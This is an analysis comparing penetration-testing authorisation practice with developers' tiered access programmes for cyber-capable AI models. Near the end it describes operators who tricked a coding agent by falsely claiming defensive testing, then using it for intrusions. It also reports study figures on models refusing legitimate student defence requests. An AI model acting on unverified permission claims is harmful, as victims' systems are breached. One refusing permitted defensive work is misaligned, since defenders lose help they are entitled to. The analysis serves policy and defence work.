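# Penetration-testing norms as a model for controlling access to cyber-capable AI models

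## What a penetration test is and how it is authorised

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The tester guesses passwords, feeds malformed input to programs and uses any weakness found to enter the system. Without permission, the same actions are a crime. In the United States, Salesforce's *Plan Your Presentation Testing Engagement* warns, unauthorised testing breaks laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even when the tester means no harm.

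AI developers, the companies that train models and decide who may use them, now have a reason to study this arrangement. Some of their models can find and exploit software flaws, so developers have to choose which customers may use them for that. They have adopted controls familiar from penetration testing, such as identity checks, signed terms and stored records. We need to know what these controls do in penetration testing to judge whether they do the same for access to AI models.

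Two documents describe penetration testing in most detail. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115, sets out the procedure for US federal agencies, and others may follow it voluntarily. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) came from practitioners. In *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released*, Kennedy (2011) recalled about twenty of them meeting during ShmooCon, a hacker convention, to fix an industry in which "penetration testing had no definition".

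Both texts are old. NIST's catalogue still lists the September 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues as the final version, and nothing on NIST's list of new publications from August to 19 November 2026 revises it. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template for US government contracts, still cites it. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) promised a version 2.0 "soon", but The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, dates version 1.0 to 2014 and lists no successor. The technical chapters are more outdated than the procedural ones. The NIST guide still explains how to find modems by dialling 10,000 telephone numbers, but its account of who must sign what needs only one correction, about cloud hosting.

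### One engagement, from first call to clean-up

In an invented example, Larkfield is a chain of dental clinics with an online booking site, a patient database and a payroll database. It is the system owner, which means it has the legal power to permit a test. It asks Tarn Security, a testing firm, to carry one out, and the firm gives the job to a tester named Joan Pell. The booking site runs on computers that Larkfield rents from a cloud company. This hosting provider also has a say in the test because it owns the machines.

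The first meeting settles the scope, which is the list of systems Pell may test and those she may not. Larkfield's manager would rather give Tarn only the company's name and let it find the systems itself, as a real intruder would have to. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the PTES chapter on what must happen before a test, addresses this common request. It puts legal limits before realism and says the tester should get an explicit list of addresses. Pell then looks up each address in the public registers to see who holds it, a check that Scarfone and colleagues also ask for. If an address belonged to a hospital or a government agency, she would be entering a network that Larkfield's consent does not cover. One address turns out to belong to the company that runs Larkfield's email, so it comes off the list. Larkfield also puts the payroll database on a written exclusion list, because it cannot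 risk a failure there.

Testing the booking site also requires its hosting provider's agreement, because under PTES a client cannot consent on the provider's behalf. Scarfone and colleagues expect an outside network's owner to agree in writing. The PTES chapter describes a request form that Amazon had to approve before anyone scanned its cloud. But by August 2026, according to 7ASecurity's *Cloud Penetration Testing* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers test their own rented resources without asking first, within published rules. The provider still consents, but it does so in advance for every customer, on conditions that Pell has to read.

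Larkfield meanwhile vets Tarn, asking for background checks and for accreditation from a body such as CREST. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports on CREST's new optional standards for testing firms that use AI.

Then Larkfield signs the authorisation letter, the document in which the system owner permits the test. PTES calls it "Permission to Test" and makes it a condition of starting. The letter states the scope, records that Larkfield knows what the testers will do and warns that testing can crash a system. The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues puts the formal approval in a longer signed plan. It also suggests a memorandum of a page or two, which Pell can show to a clinic manager who questions what she is doing and wants someone to call. PTES, written by testers, calls for the customer to promise not to hold them liable for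 crashes, while the NIST guide, written for the customer's side, proposes that outside testers carry some of the risk and perhaps pay for damage.

The rules of engagement cover how Pell works. NIST (2008) defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints on a security test, which the parties agree before it starts. They also exempt Pell, within limits, from Larkfield's own ban on attacking its computers. Scarfone and colleagues provide a template, and a much shortened version for Larkfield might read as follows.

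| Heading | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Personnel | Joan Pell and one colleague, by name; Larkfield's head of security and a deputy, with numbers that somebody answers day and night |
| Schedule | Ten nights in March, 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Site and equipment | Two Tarn laptops at Tarn's office, using two listed internet addresses; a list of approved tools |
| Incidents | When to stop, whom to ring, who may let testing resume |
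| Targets | Booking site, patient database, six office servers; payroll database and email excluded |
| Permitted methods | Scanning, exploiting flaws, guessing passwords at one try per account per hour |
| Forbidden methods | Flooding a system with traffic; opening patient records |
| Data handling | Encrypted storage; deletion after the final report |
| Reporting | A short note each morning; a full report two weeks after the last night |
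| Signatures | Pell for Tarn; the head of security for Larkfield |

The limit on password guessing comes from a real firm's terms, Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*. Faster guessing can lock staff out of their accounts. Pell is also banned from opening patient records, so she needs another way to prove that she could have opened them. The usual proof in PTES is a picture of the database's structure and file permissions.

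On the first night Pell scans the listed addresses to see which programs respond, and compares their version numbers with public lists of known flaws. The booking site runs an old release that appears on one of these lists. An automatic scanner would only report a possible weakness. Pell runs an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, because a successful break-in confirms the flaw and shows what lies behind it. The exploit works and gives her an administrator's powers over the server. She rings Larkfield at once, since a flaw that serious should not wait for the report, and begins searching again with her new access. Scarfone and colleagues draw this return from attack to discovery as a loop. Testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would.

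For every step, she logs the date and time, her name, the machine she works from, the machine she targets, the tool, the command and any comment. Larkfield can use the log to distinguish her actions from a real attacker's, and Tarn can use it to defend itself if a server fails and somebody blames the test.

On the third night, Pell finds a file on the booking server containing a password that would open the payroll database. She doesn't have permission to use it. To depart from the rules, she needs consent, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or the person in command. She asks the head of security, who refuses. In her report, she will note that the password exists and that she did not try it.

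Two nights later Pell finds a hidden program on an office server that gives an outsider control of it. Her log has no record of anything that would explain it. As the rules require, she stops work on that server and calls the emergency contact, and Larkfield's staff take over. Scarfone and colleagues recommend halting the test until the client has dealt with the incident and approved a restart, though they add that in many cases testing needs to stop only on the affected systems. Pell keeps testing other systems, and the head of security lets her resume work on the server two days later.

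The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to fix it. An attacker could use the report to rob Larkfield, so Tarn encrypts it. Pell removes the tools and files she left behind, Larkfield closes the accounts it made for her, and Tarn wipes the test data from its laptops. Some clients bar outside testers from the data once the report is delivered. In that case, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that a qualified member of the client's staff verify the wiping.

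### Models that can do a tester's work

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that writes and runs code well enough to find or exploit software flaws. Such a model could do much of Pell's work on the first night: read the version number, look up the flaw, write an exploit, try it, correct it and try again. A model set up to act by itself over many steps like this is called an agent. Paubox's *NIST seeks public input on overhauling vulnerability database for AI era* reports that NIST has asked the public how to overhaul its national database of software flaws, partly out of concern that language models are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws at scale. Developers have begun to set up access programmes for such models. One is Project Glasswing, the testing initiative in which Anthropic unveiled its Mythos Preview model, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release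 of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

People can use a model through its developer's service or by running it themselves. In the first case, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests with a classifier (a separate program that blocks some of them), keep a copy of what the user asked, and close the account. In the second case, the user holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run it with enough computing power and no link to the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and a thief could copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. The developer never receives the holder's requests and has no account to close, and the holder can train the model further until it stops refusing. Larkfield doesn't face this problem with Pell, because it can send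 her home and nobody can copy her.

Even with a hosted model, the developer has trouble telling who is asking. Suppose Pell requests code that breaks into the old release of the booking software. She needs it to confirm the flaw, but an intruder targeting Larkfield would want the same code and might ask for it in the same words. Security people call such code dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Pell could mention her authorisation letter in the request, but so could the intruder. Even a request that sounds criminal, such as one for code that slips past an alarm, could come from a tester, since Scarfone and colleagues list knowledge of how to evade detection among the skills a tester needs. Some requests, such as one for a ransom note, do reveal a criminal purpose, but by then the break-in has probably happened.

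Larkfield's security staff have a similar difficulty, even though they see the attack arriving on their own network. To know that it is a test, they need Pell's log and the rules of engagement, which list Tarn's addresses. A developer generally has less to go on, only an account and a request that may not name a target.

Penetration testing avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the target's owner. Larkfield knows what it can bear to lose and has the legal power to consent, so its signature is enough to authorise the test. The makers of Pell's tools have no part in the decision. Scarfone and colleagues describe BackTrack, a free, publicly available collection of over 300 security tools, and ask that a tool come from a well-established source and contain no malicious code of its own. The profession's norms developed around what a named person does to a named system, with the tools widely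 available.

The developer of a cyber-capable model decides who may use it, often without knowing which systems the user will use it on, and the owners of those systems have no part in the decision. Larkfield could refuse Pell access to the payroll database because it owned the database. A developer that gives Pell access to a model has no such authority over the database, and if she asks the model for help with that password, the developer may have no way of knowing that Larkfield has already refused.

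## The access tiers AI developers now use for cyber-capable models

The big AI companies can seldom check the target, so they mostly judge the user. They sort customers into access tiers, levels of permission that determine which model a user gets and which safeguards apply. If Pell used an ordinary account to ask for an exploit against the old booking software, the request would probably fail, but the same request from an account in the right tier could get her working code. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such programmes, and all three have rebuilt or extended them since the summer.

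### OpenAI, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In these challenges, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened the safeguards for vetted customers doing security work.

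The first model made for these customers, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a week earlier for a small group of large companies, and AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's model as a direct reply, offered more widely to verified defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber was less likely to refuse requests and could reverse-engineer compiled programs without their source code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June.

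OpenAI then had three levels of access. Anybody could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards to review code, patch it and think through how an attacker might approach a system. Approved users of the same model could also analyse malware and check whether a reported flaw was real. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming, in which a team acts as a real attacker would. Users approved for the general model did not automatically get GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI warned that buying a contract would not guarantee access to it either. Customers could use their access only on systems they owned, operated or had explicit permission to test.

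On 10 August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the approved levels into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. The controls include identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, which are signed statements by the applicant that something is true and which the developer might not check.

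Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. The company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating dangerous abilities. It had rated earlier models "high", a lower level. OpenAI made Astra generally available in September but did not give everyone access to all its cyber abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

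OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that even among Red customers, only a small, selected group could use it at first, and that OpenAI planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of them were previously unknown. That was more than five times the number of Linux flaws exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the best models for such work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

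OpenAI released its strongest models in stages while also trying to bring more people into the lower tier. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, the company commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that run essential services. In November it let more organisations and independent researchers test Astra early through Blue.

### Anthropic's three tiers

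Anthropic first gave a short list of organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. A separate Cyber Verification Program offered other security professionals a single level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided this programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of each tier as of December.

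| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malware, building ways to detect attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
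| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Larkfield's own security staff would fit Defense Access. Tarn would apply for Red Team Access and would need further approval before using the model on a client's systems. If Pell left Tarn to work alone, she could apply only for Defense Access, however skilled she was, but OpenAI would at least consider her for Daybreak Red.

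Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. The applicant has to show that it has permission to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into this tier without asking them to seek new approval for its current models.

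The caps on users work much like the personnel entry in Larkfield's rules of engagement. In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. But because one person can run several agents, the cap limits how many people could misuse the access more than how much attacking they could do with it.

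Some activities stay off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Larkfield also forbade Pell to flood its systems with traffic, but a different client could have ordered that test. Anthropic's rules prohibit these activities even if the client consents. An intruder can evade the ban on stated malicious purposes by not stating one.

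### Google's head start for defenders

Google began with a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July and offered only to governments and trusted partners in a limited pilot. Google made it by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further to change its behavior, so that it would find, confirm and patch flaws cheaply.

The Fairwind Program formalized this in September. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others build on. Partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a set of tools that lets the model find flaws and write and test fixes. They had to agree to give access only to their own security, incident response and penetration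 testing staff, and to use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

A few weeks later, Google used Fairwind to release its leading general model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Argon on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Selected defenders in the programme were its first users (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They got it without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

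Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains this order by describing early access as a way for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services to build better defences before new threats arrive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes Fairwind under "trusted access" in its chapter on safety measures, next to safeguards that act while the model is running. Google therefore treats the choice of first users as a safety measure in itself. The value of this head start depends on how many flaws the partners can repair before attackers have a model as good, and finding a flaw is often quicker than getting every customer to install the fix.

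### Removing classifiers or training a different model

A classifier outside a hosted model may block a request, or the model itself may refuse because it was trained to. A developer can loosen either safeguard. Switching off the classifiers for one account leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the developer can switch the classifiers back on immediately. Making the model refuse less usually takes more training, which produces a second model that the developer must keep from everyone outside the access tier it was made for.

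OpenAI uses both methods. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol because they were also blocking legitimate defensive work. But Sol itself still refuses some dual-use requests. OpenAI's example is penetration testing of production systems (the live systems a business depends on), which is the work Pell does. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol for this kind of work, and trained it to refuse less and perform better at certain specialised tasks.

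To measure the difference, the company assembled a set of advanced requests, such as asking the model to bypass a login, gain higher privileges on a machine, or link several flaws into one attack. It then counted how often each model complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
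| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers gained only half a percentage point, because Sol was already refusing nearly all of these requests itself. The more permissive training removed most of those refusals. For attack work, then, nearly all of the added access comes from moving from Blue to Red, rather than from an ordinary account to Blue.

I would not read more into the numbers than that, because OpenAI designed the test and a completed request is not necessarily a working attack. The test also concentrates on the requests a cautious model is most likely to refuse, so it can't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, where the classifiers may have been the main obstacle. Classifiers also act as a second barrier when somebody tricks the model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak"), and a Blue account no longer has that barrier.

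Sol evidently does write exploits in some settings, so its refusals do not mean that it lacks the skill. ExploitBench tests whether an agent can turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Within the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol on a Blue account did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, an easier test of the same kind, but worse on a test that also graded the written report. Much of what Red adds therefore comes from fewer refusals.

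One request OpenAI published was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. It included no client, target or claim of permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol with and without Blue. Pell could use such a program to show what an intruder might take from a clinic's laptop, and a thief could use it to steal the same things. Once a model answers requests like this, the developer has to do most of its judging when it approves the account, and afterwards it relies heavily on monitoring.

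All three of Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ mainly in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards around those models. Anthropic says approved users will face fewer blocks from classifiers, but warns them to expect some blocks and refusals on permitted work.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. In effect, this puts flagged users in a tier below the ordinary one without any application.

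### The reasoning behind tiers

Researchers made a general case for such programmes in 2025, under the name "differential access". They objected that developers restricted capabilities based on how people might misuse them, without asking which defenders could use them safely. Attackers might get similar abilities anyway by using open-weight models, stealing models or training their own, in which case restricting everyone could leave defenders worse off. The researchers wanted developers to distribute access so that defenders gained more from it than attackers.

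They proposed three approaches. "Promote Access" is for low-risk capabilities, which a developer can release openly or even subsidise. "Manage Access" is for riskier capabilities and requires users to identify themselves and accept monitoring. "Deny by Default" is for capabilities that would give a user something like the offensive power of a state, and it admits only a few defenders. The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. A defender ranks higher if it can handle the model securely and if many other people depend on its work. Larkfield would rank low on both counts, and the maker of a popular phone operating system would rank high.

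As of December 2026, developers mix the approaches. OpenAI's subsidies promote access, Blue and Defense Access manage it, and Specialized Access nearly denies it by default.

The proposal also included four example schemes. In one, developers and governments help companies build AI security products for energy suppliers. Another brings together a small group of companies central to the world's software so that they can find flaws in their products before release. Project Glasswing and the early Fairwind partnerships resemble this second scheme.

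The scheme closest to the tiers now in use would authorise independent security researchers, who find many of the flaws in open-source software. Tens of thousands of them may have the skill to help. Most users would get a model with a filter that blocks dual-use requests, such as one for an exploit that demonstrates a flaw. Researchers who had proved their identity could make these requests, but they would have to authenticate themselves each time they used the advanced features and might have to accept more detailed logging. The proposal recommended that governments consider legal protection, or "safe harbour", for developers that ran such a scheme with proper safeguards and for the researchers using it. Without this protection, developers might refuse access for fear of being sued.

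Daybreak follows this design fairly closely, since individuals can apply to both tiers. Anthropic follows it only in part. Its individual members can study malware and check whether a flaw is real, but they can't develop exploits, because that requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. This substantially limits what a lone researcher can do.

For the most dangerous models, the proposal suggested that a developer or government keep the model to itself and run it on behalf of important defenders, selling them the results rather than access. The operator could warn them of new flaws or run automated penetration tests that imitate a hostile state. The aim was to avoid an "offensive overhang", in which defenders face attackers with advanced AI and have nothing comparable to test themselves with. However, realistic tests might require access to the defender's most sensitive systems,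 and the operator might be able to share only an edited account of how it got in. If an intelligence agency took part, customers might worry that it would keep the weaknesses it found secret for its own use. A private developer might have to charge more than the neediest customers could afford.

Parts of this scheme already exist. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber on Chrome's JavaScript engine, found two flaws that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Anthropic lets approved firms run its models for clients who see only the finished work. In a full version, the developer would be doing Tarn's job, so it would need the client's permission before touching anything and would know which systems it was attacking.

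Another 2025 paper goes further and argues that access controls can resolve the dual-use problem. A developer that knows Pell works for an accredited firm can answer a question it would refuse from a stranger, without inferring her purpose from the wording. The argument holds for strangers, and it explains why all three companies built these programmes. But access controls don't help with the payroll database, since Pell had passed every check and Larkfield still said no. An attacker who steals an approved researcher's account also gets the access that came with it, so tiers make such accounts more worth stealing.

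Tiers that favour large or well-connected organisations could also exclude researchers who would have done good work. Security researchers have traditionally shared tools and knowledge openly, partly because more people looking at a program find more of its faults. The 2025 proposal acknowledged the risk of excluding good researchers and urged developers to explain how they choose who gets access.

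### How the parts of a penetration test correspond

Most parts of Larkfield's arrangement with Tarn have some counterpart in the December 2026 programmes, though a few are loose.

| Part of a penetration test | Nearest counterpart in model access |
|---|---|
| Authorisation letter from the system owner | A requirement to use the model only for authorised work; Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test |
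| Vetting of the testing firm | Identity or business verification, with more evidence for higher tiers |
| Scope | A general category, such as the customer's own systems; OpenAI advises customers to specify the systems themselves |
| Permitted methods | The kinds of work allowed in each tier |
| Forbidden methods | Bans that apply in every tier, enforced partly by refusals and classifiers |
| Named personnel | Approved users, with Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25; Google limits Fairwind to partners' internal security teams |
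| Agreed dates and hours | No close counterpart; access can continue from one job to the next |
| Emergency contact and power to stop the test | Monitoring by the developer, which can narrow or withdraw access |
| Tester's log | Data retention, the developer's storage of prompts and answers |
| Contract between client and tester | Programme terms between developer and user, which the target's owner does not sign |

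## Permission from the owner of the target

The owner's signature does most of the legal work in a penetration test, and the developers' programmes have nothing that the target's owner signs.

### What permission changes in law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under its text (GovInfo, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*), a person can commit an offence by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access he has. A stranger who breaks into the booking site has no authorisation, but the case of a tester who oversteps hers is harder.

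In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 2021 in favour of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. The licence-plate database was open to Van Buren, so his motive for using it made no difference. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry".

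ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that the Supreme Court left open whether a limit on computer access has to be technical, like a password, or can be a contract term. This matters to penetration testers because most of the limits on their work are written terms.

In May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice largely settled what its own prosecutors need to show to bring charges over unauthorised computer access. Under *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, a charge of exceeding authorised access requires a boundary set by code or configuration. A charge of access without authorisation requires that nobody with the power to permit the access had done so "under any circumstances", and that the defendant knew the relevant facts. Breaking a contract condition does not automatically cancel a person's permission, but the owner can cancel it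 by clearly telling them so.

If Pell scanned the booking site at noon instead of at night, she would break the rules of engagement and Tarn might lose a client, but federal prosecutors would probably not charge her. Using the password she found to open the payroll database would be far more serious, because she knew that Larkfield had excluded that database entirely and that it was password-protected. If the head of security wrote to tell her to stop, any later scan would be unauthorised, even if it fell within the dates in the letter.

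Under the same policy, prosecutors should decline a case when the evidence shows good-faith security research. The research must be done solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The definition does not require the owner's consent, so the policy gives some protection to researchers who have no authorization letter.

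The manual offers little protection. It creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court, state prosecutors can ignore it, and lawyers writing on Mondaq note that it has no effect on civil claims. Its test also depends on the person's purpose, which a prosecutor can investigate afterwards using the suspect's messages and devices. An AI developer has to guess the user's purpose before the model answers.

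Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no good-faith exception. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. A researcher who knowingly enters a hospital's system without consent commits the basic offence even if they only intend to warn the hospital.

Lord Arbuthnot proposed an amendment in 2022 that would have created a defence. One part of it depended on whether the owner would have consented to the test if he had known its circumstances and the reasons for it (Parallel Parliament, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate*, 2022). Without signed permission, a court would have had to consider what the owner would have agreed to. Parliament did not adopt the amendment.

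The government has since promised a defence of its own, which Security Minister Dan Jarvis pledged in December 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 announced plans to amend the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports the details from people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. It would protect only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000, and they would have to do the scanning personally. The proposals did not address whether a scan by an AI agent would count.

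Pell doesn't need this defence while she works for Larkfield, because Larkfield has consented. She would need it if she noticed, on her own time, that another clinic was running the same outdated booking software. Under the plans as briefed, she could scan the site and report the version number, but not run the exploit that would persuade a sceptical clinic to act.

The law had not changed by July 2026, when the government still expected to put the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. (The National Security (State Threats) Act, which Parliament passed that summer, is a separate law.) The same package includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what suspected hackers may do before any conviction. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*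 (Poireault, 2026) reports that these orders are due in late 2027 or early 2028.

### The Iowa courthouse

An authorisation letter protects a tester only if its signer has the power to give permission. In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa around midnight. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired them to test its computers and buildings. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says they had authorisation for physical tests at five locations. The rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks, according to *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

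The testers set off an alarm, and when deputies came, they showed their papers. According to the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, six officers from two agencies confirmed that the state courts had ordered the job and told the men they could go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and sent them to jail. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports. The two men faced a felony burglary charge. Prosecutors reduced it to trespassing in October and dropped it before a trial expected the following April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*.

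The judicial branch, which had signed the agreement, did not defend its testers. SC Magazine quotes its statement that the agreement had not been meant to include "the forced entry into a building". The sheriff also disputed the branch's power over the courthouse. Both disagreements existed before the test and could have come out in a meeting. But the courts wanted to keep the test from law enforcement to make it realistic, so the sheriff had no chance to object until the men were inside.

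DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. The settlement paid them to drop the suit and did not decide whether the courts or the sheriff could permit the break-in, though they see it as confirmation that their work was authorised. Their lawyer, Diaz, calls the affair a "turf war" and adds that the judicial branch had immunity, so they could not hold the body that hired them to account in court.

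Larkfield would have made a similar mistake if its letter had covered the email company's address, which came off the list after Pell's check.

### Permission given to strangers

A bug bounty programme gives authorisation through a public notice instead of a letter. A company lists the systems that outsiders may test, the methods it forbids and the place to send reports, and it pays for flaws it did not know about. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who keep to the terms. The permission comes from the system owner, as it does in Larkfield's letter, but the owner doesn't know who will do the testing. It usually has no named personnel or agreed nights to rely on, so it has to set the scope cautiously. Larkfield might let strangers test its booking site, but it would be rash to let them test its patient database.

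Under Anthropic's terms, bug bounty research counts as "internal use" if the researcher works independently and follows the bounty programme's rules. Every approved tier covers internal use.

For a developer, bounty terms are easier to check than Pell's letter because anybody can read them. If a user names a target, the developer could check the company's website to see whether the terms cover that system. The developer still could not tell whether the user meant to report the flaw or sell it.

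### What a model makes of a claim

With a private test, the developer usually has only the user's word that the target's owner has given permission. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and telling the model that it was doing defensive testing. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The company detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, closing accounts and notifying victims.

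Any of those organisations could have exposed the lie, but nobody had asked them whether they had given permission. The operators claimed permission in a sentence or two, and a claim that easy to make is poor evidence, whoever makes it.

Older models already seem to have refused requests more often when they included a claim of permission, even an honest one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. It used keyword lists to detect refusals and to find requests that mentioned permission, with phrases such as "blue team" (the defenders) or "authorized".

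| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| No mention of permission | 11.6% |
| Permission mentioned | 21.8% |
| Attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", no mention of permission | 28.7% |
| Attack vocabulary and permission mentioned | 50.0% |

Students who mentioned permission were refused nearly twice as often. The tasks may have caused the refusals, since students may have mentioned permission mostly when asking for something that sounded bad. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had the requests reworded to remove the claim of permission but keep the technical content, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to write a program that tries default passwords across a network for "a cybersecurity competition try-out", but complied when the user called the try-out a "challenge" and dropped a line about training "cyber athletes".

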